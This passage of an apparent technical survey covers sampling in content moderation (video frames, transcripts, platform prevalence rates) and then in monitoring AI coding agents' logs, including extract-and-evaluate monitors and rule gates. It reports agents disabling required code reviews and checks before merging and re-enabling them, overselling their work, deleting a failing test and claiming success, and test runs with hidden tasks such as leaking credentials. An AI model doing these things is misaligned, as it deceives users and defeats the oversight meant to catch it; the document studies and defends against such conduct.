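In a simulation, the researchers found that a segment shorter than 6 per cent of a video contains at most one of 16 evenly spaced frames. One harmful frame is enough for a system that scores each frame separately and uses the highest score. A video language model that answers from all 16 frames together may give that frame little weight, much as averaging the scores dilutes a brief violation.

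ShareGPT4Video selects keyframes and still omitted 98 per cent of the clips. The researchers conclude that the small number of frames matters more than how a model chooses them. Recognition misses explain the result at least as well, because many keyframe selectors are designed to find sudden changes to unrelated footage. Separating the two causes would require knowing which samples contained a harmful frame.

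The other two tests rule out coverage misses, because any frame the model sampled would show the harm. The average omission rate was still between 71 and 100 per cent. The researchers suggest that merging neighbouring parts of a picture to save tokens can blur a small inset, and that the language model may then give too little weight to the visual evidence that remains.

The researchers tested the second reason on LLaVA-Video. Using the same videos, they compared the full model's answers with answers read directly from its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. Both did well on harmless videos, but the full model did much worse on harmful ones. The evidence had therefore reached the encoder, but the model lost it before answering.

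Some of the clips may also have been hard to recognise in any setting. When the researchers enlarged the corner inset for LLaVA-Video, omissions fell below 20 per cent in all three categories once it filled a quarter of the picture. But the omission rate for crime rose and fell as the inset grew from there to fill the whole picture, leaving nothing else for the model to process.

Even a "yes" was weak evidence that a model had found the harm. The researchers asked a model for the time, place and nature of the crime in several videos it had correctly flagged. The time was wrong in all nine examples they give. In one, the harm began 51 seconds into a video of less than two minutes, and the model placed it at 59 minutes. The model's descriptions often matched harmless parts of the original video. An operator should ask the model for a time and check the frames there before counting a "yes" as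 a detection.

### Newer models and harm spread across a video

The five models in that study date from 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, tested more than 30 models, including several from 2026, on a different problem. The parts of each harmful video look harmless separately, so a model that fails to connect them has a context miss. The team planned the videos with language models, made them with video generators, and had people check the results. The final set has 9,725 videos, including some harmless ones on similar subjects.

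In a test with 20 participants, those who watched whole videos recognised as harmful 96 per cent of the videos whose harm lay only in the pictures. Those who saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order, recognised 2.5 per cent.

The table shows how many of these picture-only videos the models identified. The researchers prompted each model first with a general moderation question and then with written rules that defined the prohibited categories. The 128 real videos came from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

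| Model | Generated, general question | Generated, written rules | Real, general question | Real, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% | 12.5% | 18.8% |

These three models wrongly flagged at most about 4 per cent of the harmless videos in any test, so they rarely raised alarms, whether correct or false. The figures may understate recall, because an answer counted only if another model judged both the verdict and the explanation correct. All three models now have successors.

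For Gemini 3.1 Pro and two older models, accuracy rose sharply as the number of frames increased to eight, but going from eight to 64 changed it by at most 1.7 percentage points. The videos were short, so eight frames probably covered most of their scenes.

Further training helped much more. Wang and colleagues trained several sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on videos accompanied by explanations of how the harm arises. For the strongest versions, accuracy on new generated videos rose by more than 60 points without falling on harmless ones. Accuracy also rose sharply on the real videos. The models' difficulty with such material therefore comes at least partly from a gap in their training, which an operator can fix without sampling more frames.

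### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook began removing the footage only after the broadcast had ended, according to Engadget's *Facebook vows to improve AI detection of terrorist videos* (2019). In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for product management, explained why its systems had not caught the broadcast sooner.

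Facebook already used AI to look for suicidal or harmful acts in live video, but the system did not flag this broadcast. Rosen attributed the failure to a lack of training data, since a detector needs many thousands of examples and attacks of this kind are rare. By his account, the system failed to recognize the attack in the footage it analyzed. Rosen did not disclose how often the system sampled live video, but even one frame every ten seconds would have yielded about 100 frames from the broadcast.

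Lowering the detector's threshold would have caused more false alarms, because video game footage can look like a real attack. Rosen warned that thousands of false alarms from games could cause reviewers to miss a real attack. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless broadcast in every thousand would send reviewers thousands of false alarms a day.

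User reports failed as a backup. The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook prioritised reports about recently live videos only if the user had reported a suicide. The first report gave a different reason, so it was not prioritised. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

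In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. Facebook's matching system had trouble because the copies differed so much. The company found more than 800 visually distinct versions, and used soundtrack matching to identify some whose pictures had changed too much for its usual system. These were also recognition misses, because the system had processed the uploads without matching them to the original.

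By these figures, Facebook stopped about 80 per cent of the known copies at upload. This percentage doesn't measure the system's recall, because the total excludes copies that nobody found.

### What a transcript leaves out

Moderation systems that check speech as text can catch spoken threats, but a transcript might read "stop it, you're hurting me" whether the speaker is laughing or screaming. The transcript also leaves out gunshots, crying and other sounds that contain no words.

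If a moderation model receives only the transcript, any harm that depends on sounds the transcript omits is a coverage miss for that model, even though the transcription program processed the whole soundtrack. A transcript can also cause false alarms when the words seem threatening but the tone and picture show that the speaker is joking.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at TikTok in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*. They compared a model that received transcripts with one that received the audio, and gave both the same accompanying information about each item. The test used about 45,500 items for sexual violations and 117,400 for violence, from three months of traffic in over 100 languages. At least three people labelled each item.

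The table gives PR-AUC, which summarises a system's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.12 for sexual violations and 0.08 for violence, equal to the share of each set that broke the rules.

| What the model received | Sexual violations | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, without retraining the vision and language parts | 0.488 | 0.562 |
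| Sound, with full retraining | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Sound helped most with sexual violations, but much of that gain came from retraining. Replacing the transcript with sound raised the score by 0.041, and full retraining added another 0.066. The improvement for violence is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Ye and colleagues note that the test cannot separate the value of tone and background noise from the harm done by transcription errors. The test also does not show how many violations either version would miss, because that depends on the threshold.

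The same study describes five ways a moderation model can go wrong during development. In the first, automatic filters tend to keep clear recordings in common languages and discard noisy or unusual ones from the training data, so the model gets few examples of the cases it will later find difficult. Developers can give the remaining examples more weight, but if the filters removed every example of a kind of violation, developers must change the filters or collect new data.

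The other four concern how the model learns from sound. It may get too little training in linking sound to language. It may learn to extract words while discarding tone and background noise. Training it to follow instructions can then make it worse at processing sound. In one version, accuracy on questions about audio rose from 34 to 71 per cent, but the speech transcription error rate also rose, from 29 to 35 per cent.

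The last failure is to judge a moderation model by its transcription accuracy, because a model that transcribes better can moderate worse. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of a model with the same total amount of training. The version with more transcription practice had a transcription error rate of 20 per cent and scored 0.459 on sexual violations. The version with more practice at answering questions about sound had an error rate of 30 per cent but scored 0.565.

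All five failures mainly cause recognition misses, which sampling more frames would not fix. The study does not count how often each failure occurs, so it cannot show what share of TikTok's misses comes from sampling.

A model that receives the sound may still fail to connect it with the picture. Wang and colleagues also tested videos whose pictures and soundtrack are harmless separately but harmful together. People who watched the whole video recognised 98 per cent of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which processes sound directly, identified 16 per cent with the general question and 36 per cent with written rules.

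### Why flagged items cannot reveal recall

Platforms publish many figures about what they remove. TikTok's February 2026 report on moderation in Europe, which Ye and colleagues cite, lists about 112 million removals in six months, 93.8 per cent of them made without human review. TikTok also says that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions were correct.

That last figure resembles precision. If it applies to removals, 976 of every 1,000 automated removals were real violations. With the same removals, recall would be 97.6 per cent if the system missed another 24 violations for every 1,000 removals, but only about 9 per cent if it missed 9,760.

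A large denominator can also make errors look small. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1 per cent of all user content. With hundreds of billions of items per quarter, that could still mean more than 100 million mistakes each quarter. The figure also does not measure how many violations stayed up.

To learn about misses, a platform has to examine material that its systems did not flag. YouTube does this for its violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the procedure:

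1. A classifier gives each video a risk score.
2. YouTube divides all views into five groups. Four correspond to ranges of the score, and the fifth contains videos that have no score yet.
3. Each day it takes a random sample of views from every group, thousands in total, and takes proportionally more from the riskier ones.
4. Trained reviewers decide whether each sampled video breaks the rules.
5. YouTube weights each group's result by the group's share of all views and adds the results.

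Suppose 80 per cent of views go to low-risk videos and 20 per cent to riskier ones, and that 0.05 per cent of views in the first group and 0.8 per cent in the second are of videos that break the rules. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2 per cent. A fifth of the violating views are in the low-risk group, and YouTube would miss them if it reviewed only videos with high scores.

Dividing the views into groups also makes the estimate more precise. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, simulated a day on which YouTube samples 4,000 views and the true rate is 0.2 per cent. The daily estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Averaging 91 such days reduces the margin of error to about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube published for early 2021.

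Google paid for Barnett's assessment. He judged the sampling method sound, but worked from descriptions of it instead of the underlying data, and did not evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

### What the published rates show

Google's estimate of the violative view rate fell roughly eightfold, from between 0.63 and 0.72 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 to between 0.08 and 0.09 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. At the 2024 rate, about 850,000 of every billion views would be of videos that break the rules.

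The rate measures exposure, not recall. It would fall if YouTube caught more violations, but also if people uploaded or watched fewer of them. A missed video that nobody watches does not affect it. Google says YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but YouTube cannot calculate recall by combining that figure with the rate, because the rate is based on views, not videos. ByteDance's view-weighted rate of missed violations, described in the previous section, has the same limit.

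A view also counts no matter how briefly the person watched. If someone closes the doctored cartoon after ten seconds, the view counts as violating even though the violence begins at second 23. The rate therefore includes some views by people who never saw the harmful part.

The measure excludes spam, as well as livestreams until they become ordinary videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. A broadcast like the one from Christchurch would not count while it was live. Rule changes also affect the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to a stricter policy on online gambling.

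The published range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who skims a long video can miss a brief violation, and a larger sample of views would not correct that.

Meta's recent estimates of prevalence, its counterpart to the violative view rate, show how much reviewers can affect the measured rate. On Facebook, the rate for violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20 per cent to 0.15–0.16 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta attributes to changes in its detection technology. On Instagram, the rate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples. The two Instagram ranges do not overlap, so a reader who saw only the numbers would probably have concluded that nudity had become more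 common.

Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. The labelling model may have the same weaknesses as the model that moderates the platform. A violation that both models miss would stay online and be left out of the prevalence estimate.

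## Agent logs: what a sample of steps can catch

In an agent log, as in a video, harm may take up only a small part of a long record. The chance that a sample includes it depends on how much of the record the monitor reads and how long the harm lasts, so most of the arithmetic for frames also works for steps. But neighbouring steps are less alike than neighbouring frames, and a reader often cannot judge one step without reading others.

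Real logs are long enough to make sampling tempting. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from software developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions, and a developer may make several requests in each. It contains 11.6 million logged events, including 2 million tool calls, so the average session has about 640 events and 110 tool calls. An earlier release averaged 460 entries per session, according to figures in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

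### How agent logs differ from video

The four seconds of violence in the doctored cartoon fill 120 frames, and almost any of them would reveal it. The deletion of the customer records takes up only two entries in the agent's log, with ordinary work on either side. Logs do contain repetition, since agents rerun tests and retry failed commands, but the harmful step may not be one of the repeated ones, so a sample can often miss it as easily as it would miss a single inserted frame.

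The number of harmful steps is also a poor measure of the damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups in one call, while another agent might break a minor formatting rule on 200 steps. A sample would almost certainly catch the formatting violations and probably miss the deletion. An operator who counted both as violations could report good recall while missing the worst cases.

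The meaning of a step can also depend on earlier steps. A violent frame usually looks violent on its own, but a command to delete a folder may be what the user asked for, and the request may be hundreds of steps back. A harmful command can also look harmless. If an agent writes a script that deletes files, names it "cleanup" and runs it 300 steps later, the step that runs the script shows only its name.

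Some real violations are just as hard to recognise from one step. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, looked for misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions. A longer version with the same title on the forum LessWrong describes an agent whose changes needed an approving review before they could be merged into a project's main code. The agent switched off that requirement and a required automated check, merged its changes, and then switched both back on. A monitor that read only the last of these steps would see an agent turning a protection on.

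Logs are easier to search than video. A program can check every entry for a deletion command or the name of an important server in a fraction of a second, without a language model, while finding a weapon in a video requires running an image classifier on every frame. Some kinds of step are also rare enough to read in full. In SWE-chat, shell commands that contact other computers make up 1.6 per cent of tool calls, or fewer than two per session. But a text search finds only wording that someone anticipated, so it would miss the script called "cleanup" and the credential that OpenAI's model handled in pieces.

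The position of a step matters too. Baumann and colleagues found that agents usually begin a request by reading and searching files, and often end it with version-control commands that save or publish the result. A monitor that read only the first steps after each request would mostly see file reads and searches.

### The chance of reading a bad step

Suppose a log has *n* steps, *m* of them bad, and a monitor reads *k* steps chosen at random. The first step it reads is harmless with probability (*n* − *m*)/*n*. If that one is harmless, the next is harmless with probability (*n* − *m* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these *k* fractions gives the chance that the monitor reads nothing bad, so

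chance of reading at least one bad step = 1 − [(*n* − *m*)/*n* × (*n* − *m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *m* − *k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1)]

A simpler formula is nearly as accurate when the bad steps are a small part of the log. Each bad step has a chance of *k/n* of being in the sample, and therefore a chance of 1 − *k/n* of escaping. If the *m* bad steps escape independently, the chance of reading at least one is

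1 − (1 − *k/n*)<sup>*m*</sup>

When a monitor reads 50 steps of a 1,000-step log, both formulas give a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad step. If the log contains ten bad steps, the chance of catching at least one is 40.3 per cent by the exact formula and 40.1 per cent by the approximation.

The monitor could instead read every twentieth step from a random starting point, which also comes to 50 steps. If ten bad steps occur in a row, ten of the 20 possible starting points lead to one of them, so the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of reading a bad step. With a random sample, the chance is the same whether or not the bad steps are adjacent.

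| Bad steps in a 1,000-step log | 50 steps at random | Every twentieth step, random start |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Ten, scattered at random | 40% | 40% |
| Ten in a row | 40% | 50% |
| Twenty in a row | 65% | 100% |

Even spacing is therefore at least as good as random choice in all four cases. As with video, it does badly if the bad steps recur at the sampling interval. It also fails if the agent can predict which steps the monitor will read.

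Reading somewhat more of the log only slightly improves the chance of catching an isolated bad step. The monitor would have to read 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad one. If ten bad steps were scattered through the log, reading about 260 steps would give the same chance of catching at least one.

As with frames, these figures are upper limits. If the monitor recognises 80 per cent of the bad steps it reads, and its errors are independent, the chance of detection falls from 5 to 4 per cent for one bad step and from 40 to about 34 per cent for ten.

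A monitor is more likely to catch a harmful step if it samples only the kinds of step that can do harm. In an average SWE-chat session, a monitor that reads 5 per cent of the events reads 32 of them and has a 5 per cent chance of catching a single harmful tool call. If it takes all 32 from the 110 tool calls, the chance rises to 29 per cent. But it then no longer reads the user's requests, the agent's explanations or the results of commands, which it may need to judge the calls.

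### Whole sessions or some steps from each

Suppose an operator has 1,000 sessions of 1,000 steps each and can read only 50,000 of those steps. It could read 50 sessions in full, or 50 steps from every session. The table shows the chance that each method reveals the violation in a particular session, assuming the monitor recognises any violating step it reads.

| What reveals the violation | 5% of sessions, read whole | 5% of steps in every session |
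|---|---|---|
| One particular step | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of ten scattered steps | 5% | 40% |
| Two particular steps read together | 5% | 0.25% |
| Three particular steps read together | 5% | 0.01% |

If 20 of the sessions contain a violation with ten recognisable steps, a monitor that reads whole sessions will find one of the violations on average, while a monitor that samples steps will find eight. Reading whole sessions works better when the monitor has to connect steps. For example, to recognise an unauthorised deletion, it may have to read both the command and the message that forbade it. A sample of steps includes both in only about one violating session in 400.

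A compromise is to read short runs of neighbouring steps. If the operator divides each log into blocks of ten steps and reads five blocks at random, the chance of reading both of two adjacent steps rises from 0.25 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. This doesn't help when the relevant instruction came much earlier, so the monitor could also read every user message. SWE-chat has about 13 user prompts per session, so adding them to a sample of 32 events would bring the total to about 45.

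In some violations, the agent fails to do something, such as run a required review before saying its work is ready to merge. Zhang's team found these especially hard to detect because the judge had to check the whole log. If a monitor reads 5 per cent of the steps and finds no review, that is almost no evidence against the agent, because the sample would miss a single-step review 95 per cent of the time.

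A monitor that reads the whole log can recognise such violations, but may still miss them. In one test in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short logs but barely better than chance on long ones, even though the longest had only 64 turns.

An operator who samples whole sessions also has to decide which logs belong to a session. In 48 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions that used Claude Code, the agent delegated at least one task to a subagent, a second agent with its own transcript. If the operator sampled 5 per cent of main logs and 5 per cent of subagent logs independently, they would read both logs of a delegated task 0.25 per cent of the time. Sampling all the logs of a task together avoids this.

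### Evidence from network traffic

Network operators have faced the same choice for decades. Computers send data in small units called packets, and the packets of one connection form a flow. A packet is comparable to a step, and a flow to a session.

*Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* (Mai, Chuah and colleagues, 2006) compared ways of sampling traffic from a large internet provider. One test used 17 hours of traffic in which a detector had found 21 sudden jumps in the number of new flows, such as those an attack can cause. The researchers ran the same detector on a random sample of packets and a random sample of whole flows, with about the same number of flows in each sample.

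| Packet sampling rate | Share of flows in either sample | Jumps found, packet sampling | Jumps found, flow sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36.7% | 19 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0% | 6 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1 | 13 |

Flow sampling seems far better here partly because it kept more packets. A random 8 per cent of whole flows contains about 8 per cent of all packets, so it is closer in size to the 1-in-10 packet sample. Those two samples found nearly the same number of jumps, 18 and 19. With much smaller samples, whole flows still did better. A sample of whole flows making up about 1.5 per cent of the traffic found 13 jumps, while a sample of 1 per cent of the packets found six.

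Fragments can also cause false alarms. Mai and colleagues tested a program that detects port scans, in which one computer probes many others for weaknesses. The program treats a flow with only an opening packet as a failed connection, and many failures as a sign of scanning. When the researchers kept one packet in ten, many normal connections shrank to one packet and looked like failures. False alarms roughly tripled, while the share of real scanners found rose only from about 80 to 81 per cent. Sampling whole flows did not cause this problem. Similarly, a monitor that reads a deletion but not the request for it may wrongly flag an agent that did what it was told.

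Sampling whole flows on a network takes a lot of computing resources because a router must first sort every packet into its flow. Agent software usually stores each session separately, so sampling whole sessions doesn't require this sorting.

Packet sampling is more likely to miss short attacks than long ones. Alikhanov, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, sampled recorded traffic that contained 13 kinds of attack. When they kept one packet in 10, about 20 per cent of malicious flows had no packets in the sample. That share rose to about 50 per cent at one packet in 100 and about 80 per cent at one in 1,000. Short flows were missed most often, as the formula for steps predicts. At one packet in 10, a flow of three packets has a 27 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, and a flow of 30 has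 a 96 per cent chance.

Alikhanov and colleagues counted every unseen malicious flow as a miss. If sampling left 30 per cent of an attack's flows visible and a detector identified all of those, its detection rate was 30 per cent. Tests of agent monitors should likewise count every unseen malicious step as a miss.

### Rare failures in software traces

Large online services also keep records called traces, which follow a single request through the many computers that handle it. A trace consists of spans, each covering one piece of the work. Recording every trace can be too expensive, so many services decide at random, as a request arrives, whether to record it. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives the example of a fixed 5 per cent rate, but *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a default of 0.1 per cent in one common tool and rates as low as 0.001 per cent in some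 working systems.

If a service traces 0.1 per cent of its requests, the chance that it has a trace of any particular failed request is one in a thousand. Engineers may know from an error report that the request failed but have no record of why. The chance of having the necessary traces is even lower when the explanation involves several requests, as when one slow request delays others in a queue. If the service samples each request independently, the chance that it has traces of three particular requests is one in a billion.

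Most of a random sample of traces is repetitive. In a test system described in *Gleaner* (2026), the most common 24.3 per cent of paths through the software accounted for 82.3 per cent of traces. Random sampling captures paths in proportion to their frequency, so a small sample may miss a particular rare path. *Gleaner* therefore favours choosing traces by their content after the requests have finished.

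*The Benefit of Hindsight* describes a system, Hindsight, in which every computer briefly keeps detailed records of all its requests in memory. When a program detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay, Hindsight gathers the complete trace from all the computers involved. This suits failures that soon produce a sign that software can recognise.

Reading agent logs takes more resources than storing them. An operator who keeps complete logs can read a session from the beginning after a complaint or an alarm. But some misconduct removes the sign that would have prompted a review. In an example from Zhang, an agent that was updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. With that test gone, an alarm that depended on failing tests would not have gone off.

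The Hindsight researchers argue that partial traces are of limited use because they lose the connection between cause and effect. *Trace Sampling 2.0* instead proposes using knowledge of the program's code to choose which spans to keep. The two positions are compatible if the selected spans preserve the important links between cause and effect. A random 5 per cent of an agent's steps would not preserve them, but a selection that kept each deletion together with the user's instructions might.

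### Estimating how often agents misbehave

Random samples are much better for measuring rates than for finding individual cases, as in the earlier example of a million agent runs. In a report for the physics laboratory CERN, Jurga and Hulbój (2007) note that packet sampling gives reliable estimates for monitoring network traffic, but that its value for detecting anomalies was still in question.

Suppose 2 per cent of an operator's sessions contain a violation, and reviewers read *N* random sessions in full without making mistakes. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to another, is

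√(0.02 × 0.98 / *N*)

If 2 per cent of sessions contain a violation, reviewers who read a random sample of 500 would find ten such sessions on average, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be about 0.6 percentage points. The estimate would usually fall between about 0.8 and 3.2 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from 10 per cent, but not from 3 per cent. Narrowing the range to within a fifth of the true rate would take about 4,700 sessions. The precision depends on how many sessions the reviewers read and hardly at all on how many exist, so an estimate from 500 sessions is almost as precise for a million sessions as for 10,000.

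A random sample of steps instead estimates the share of steps that are bad. Suppose there are again 1,000 sessions of 1,000 steps. If 20 sessions each contain ten bad steps, 0.02 per cent of all steps are bad. The share is the same if 200 sessions each contain one. Reading a random 5 per cent of the steps would turn up about ten bad steps in either case, although ten times as many sessions contain violations in the second. An operator who wants to know how many sessions go wrong should therefore sample whole sessions.

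Transluce's study gives an idea of how often to expect two kinds of behaviour. In "monitor evasion", an agent weakens a check or review of its work without permission. In "overselling", it gives the user a misleadingly favourable account of its work. Zhang's team counted a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use. Claude Opus 5 judged each log against written rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict and could overturn it.

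| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The first figure represents about 95 sessions and the second, after rounding, at most one. A sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions would contain nine or ten severe evasions on average. If the overselling rate in Transluce's own sessions is 0.1 per cent, a sample of 500 of those sessions would contain no severe cases about 60 per cent of the time. An operator who finds no severe cases in 500 sessions can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 0.6 per cent.

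The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, so a rate from one group of users may not apply to another. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasions in SWE-chat, possibly because that person's sessions had explicit rules about code review. The other users' cases make up only about 1 per cent of all sessions. Many coding sessions have no review for an agent to evade, so the rate depends partly on how many checks users set up.

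The judging method probably makes the rates too low. The second model could remove a false accusation but could not add a case that the first had missed. Under the rules, the judge also had to treat unclear evidence of severity as a "no". The rates also exclude less severe behaviour. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, though most of these cases may not involve misconduct.

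SWE-chat does not receive the log of a session if the user throws away everything the agent produced, and such sessions may be more likely than others to have gone badly. If a tenth of all sessions were missing and 10 per cent of those contained a severe evasion, the true rate would be 2.7 per cent instead of 1.9, and reading more of the recorded sessions would not correct the estimate. More generally, sampling assumes a complete log, but *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring.

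### The cost of rereading a growing log

To stop a violation, an operator has to check the log while the agent is still working. The latest steps may be unclear without the earlier ones, and the simplest solution is for the monitor to reread the log from the start at every check.

For a 1,000-step log checked every 50 steps, the monitor reads 50 steps, then 100, then 150, and so on up to 1,000. These 20 readings add up to 10,500 steps. For a log of *n* steps checked every *s* steps, the total is

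*n* × (*n/s* + 1) / 2

if *s* divides *n* exactly.

| Steps between checks | Steps read, 1,000-step log | Steps read, 2,000-step log |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,500 | 21,000 |
| 50 | 10,500 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 50,500 | 201,000 |
| 1 | 500,500 | 2,001,000 |

Doubling the length of the log roughly quadruples the amount of text to read, so checking long tasks this way quickly becomes expensive. Some providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which lowers the bill but does not change this pattern.

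Reading only the new steps at each check would bring the total for the shorter log back to 1,000. The monitor would then miss any violation that depends on an earlier step. If it also reread the previous 50 steps each time, it would read 1,950 in total and could connect events that happen close together. It could also reread the user's instructions at each check.

Another option is to carry forward a written summary of the earlier steps, but a summary may leave out a detail that becomes important only later. The captions in ByteDance's video system had a similar weakness.

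Even if each check rereads the whole log, checking every 50 steps can catch a harmful call too late. If the call runs just after one check, the agent may take another 49 steps before the next. Checking before every step would remove this delay, but rereading the whole log each time would mean reading about 500 times as many steps as the log contains.

An operator who only needs to find violations afterwards can read each log once, after the session ends. Checking one 1,000-step log every 50 steps while the agent works takes as much effort as reading ten finished logs of the same length.

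## Reading every step cheaply and a few closely

A monitor that reads one step in twenty will usually miss a single harmful step, and one that rereads a growing log at every check uses too much compute on long tasks. A system can instead process every step with little compute and have a more careful reader examine only part of the log. This resembles a video cascade, except that the first stage mostly selects steps within one log rather than whole uploads.

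### Extract and evaluate

In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, which Rauno Arike and colleagues introduced in 2026, one model reads the whole log and selects steps for another to judge. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested a version that works in four steps:

1. The extractor reads the user's request and the complete log, in which each step has a number.
2. It selects at least ten steps that bear on whether the agent misbehaved. It gives no verdict, and if nothing looks suspicious it selects steps that show the agent following its instructions.
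3. The evaluator reads the request and the selected steps, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100.
4. The operator investigates the run if the score exceeds a threshold, set so that only a chosen share of harmless runs, such as 5 per cent, would exceed it.

The extractor still reads everything, so the amount of reading doesn't fall. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the method used an average of 33,500 input tokens per run. But the evaluator has only a few steps to assess, so the operator can afford a better model for that role.

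The test runs came from a deliberately difficult set. In each harmful run, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ordinary system administration task and a hidden harmful one, such as sending out credentials or granting itself extra privileges. The designers reworked the runs to look less suspicious and removed the agent's reasoning from them. The table gives results on 200 harmful and 200 harmless runs, with the threshold set at a 5 per cent false positive rate. Both stages received the hints described below.

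| Extractor | Evaluator | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |

Most of the gain comes from improving the evaluator. With Qwen3.6-Flash in both roles, running the evaluator five times on the same selected steps and averaging the scores raised recall further, from 51 to 60 per cent. This takes much less compute than reading the whole log five times.

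### Hints from program analysis

Ben-Levi and colleagues then used ordinary software to annotate the log before either model read it. The software produces three kinds of hint.

The first links steps that touch the same file, software package or outside address. In the earlier "cleanup" script example, a hint at the step that runs the script would point back to the step that wrote it.

Security scanners produce the second kind. They search each step for passwords and keys, and check each step and the two before it for 16 suspicious patterns, such as changes to a firewall.

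For the third, a language model reads only the user's request and writes a "task contract", a list of the operations the request permits. A program then compares the agent's actions with that list. If the user asked for a fix to a failing test, the contract would allow edits and test runs but not deleting customer records, so the program would flag any such deletion.

The hints added 16 to 19 per cent to the input tokens, and writing the contract took about 2,500 more tokens. On the full set of 1,037 harmful and 620 harmless runs, the hints raised recall for five of the six small models used as monitors, by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 for the stronger ones. The best recall, again from Qwen3.6-Flash, was still only 51.8 per cent.

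To find out what the hints corrected, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 misses by monitors without hints.

| What went wrong | Misses | Corrected by hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the harmful action | 621 | 24% |
| It noticed only part of the action | 34 | 21% |
| It described the action but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| It recognised the harm but scored it too low | 272 | 32% |

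It is less clear which hints matter. Removing the links between steps raised GPT-5.4-mini's recall from 43 to 51 per cent, and removing the contract's findings raised GPT-4.1-mini's from 18 to 30 per cent. These tests used only 200 harmless runs, and each threshold depended on about ten of those runs. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

*The Oversight Gap* gives simpler evidence that monitors benefit from an explicit check. In one test, an assistant sometimes leaked another customer's data in an obvious way, for example by giving a blood group as a delivery address. Seven language models judged an average of 58.9 per cent of cases correctly, which rose to 83.8 per cent when the researcher added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. A 20-line program judged every case correctly, which suggests using ordinary code for such checks where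 possible.

### A rule gate before each action

The first stage can also be a program without a language model. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) place a set of rules, called a gate, in front of a language model that checks actions before they run. Some rules test only the proposed action, for example its type of command. Others detect a sequence of actions, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending something out.

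If a rule matches, the language model reads the recent part of the log and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that checks the actions, also writes the rules. It starts with a single rule that selects any action that could change something or send information out. It then studies the mistakes on a set of practice runs and proposes new rules and new instructions for the checker. The system accepts a revision only if it raises

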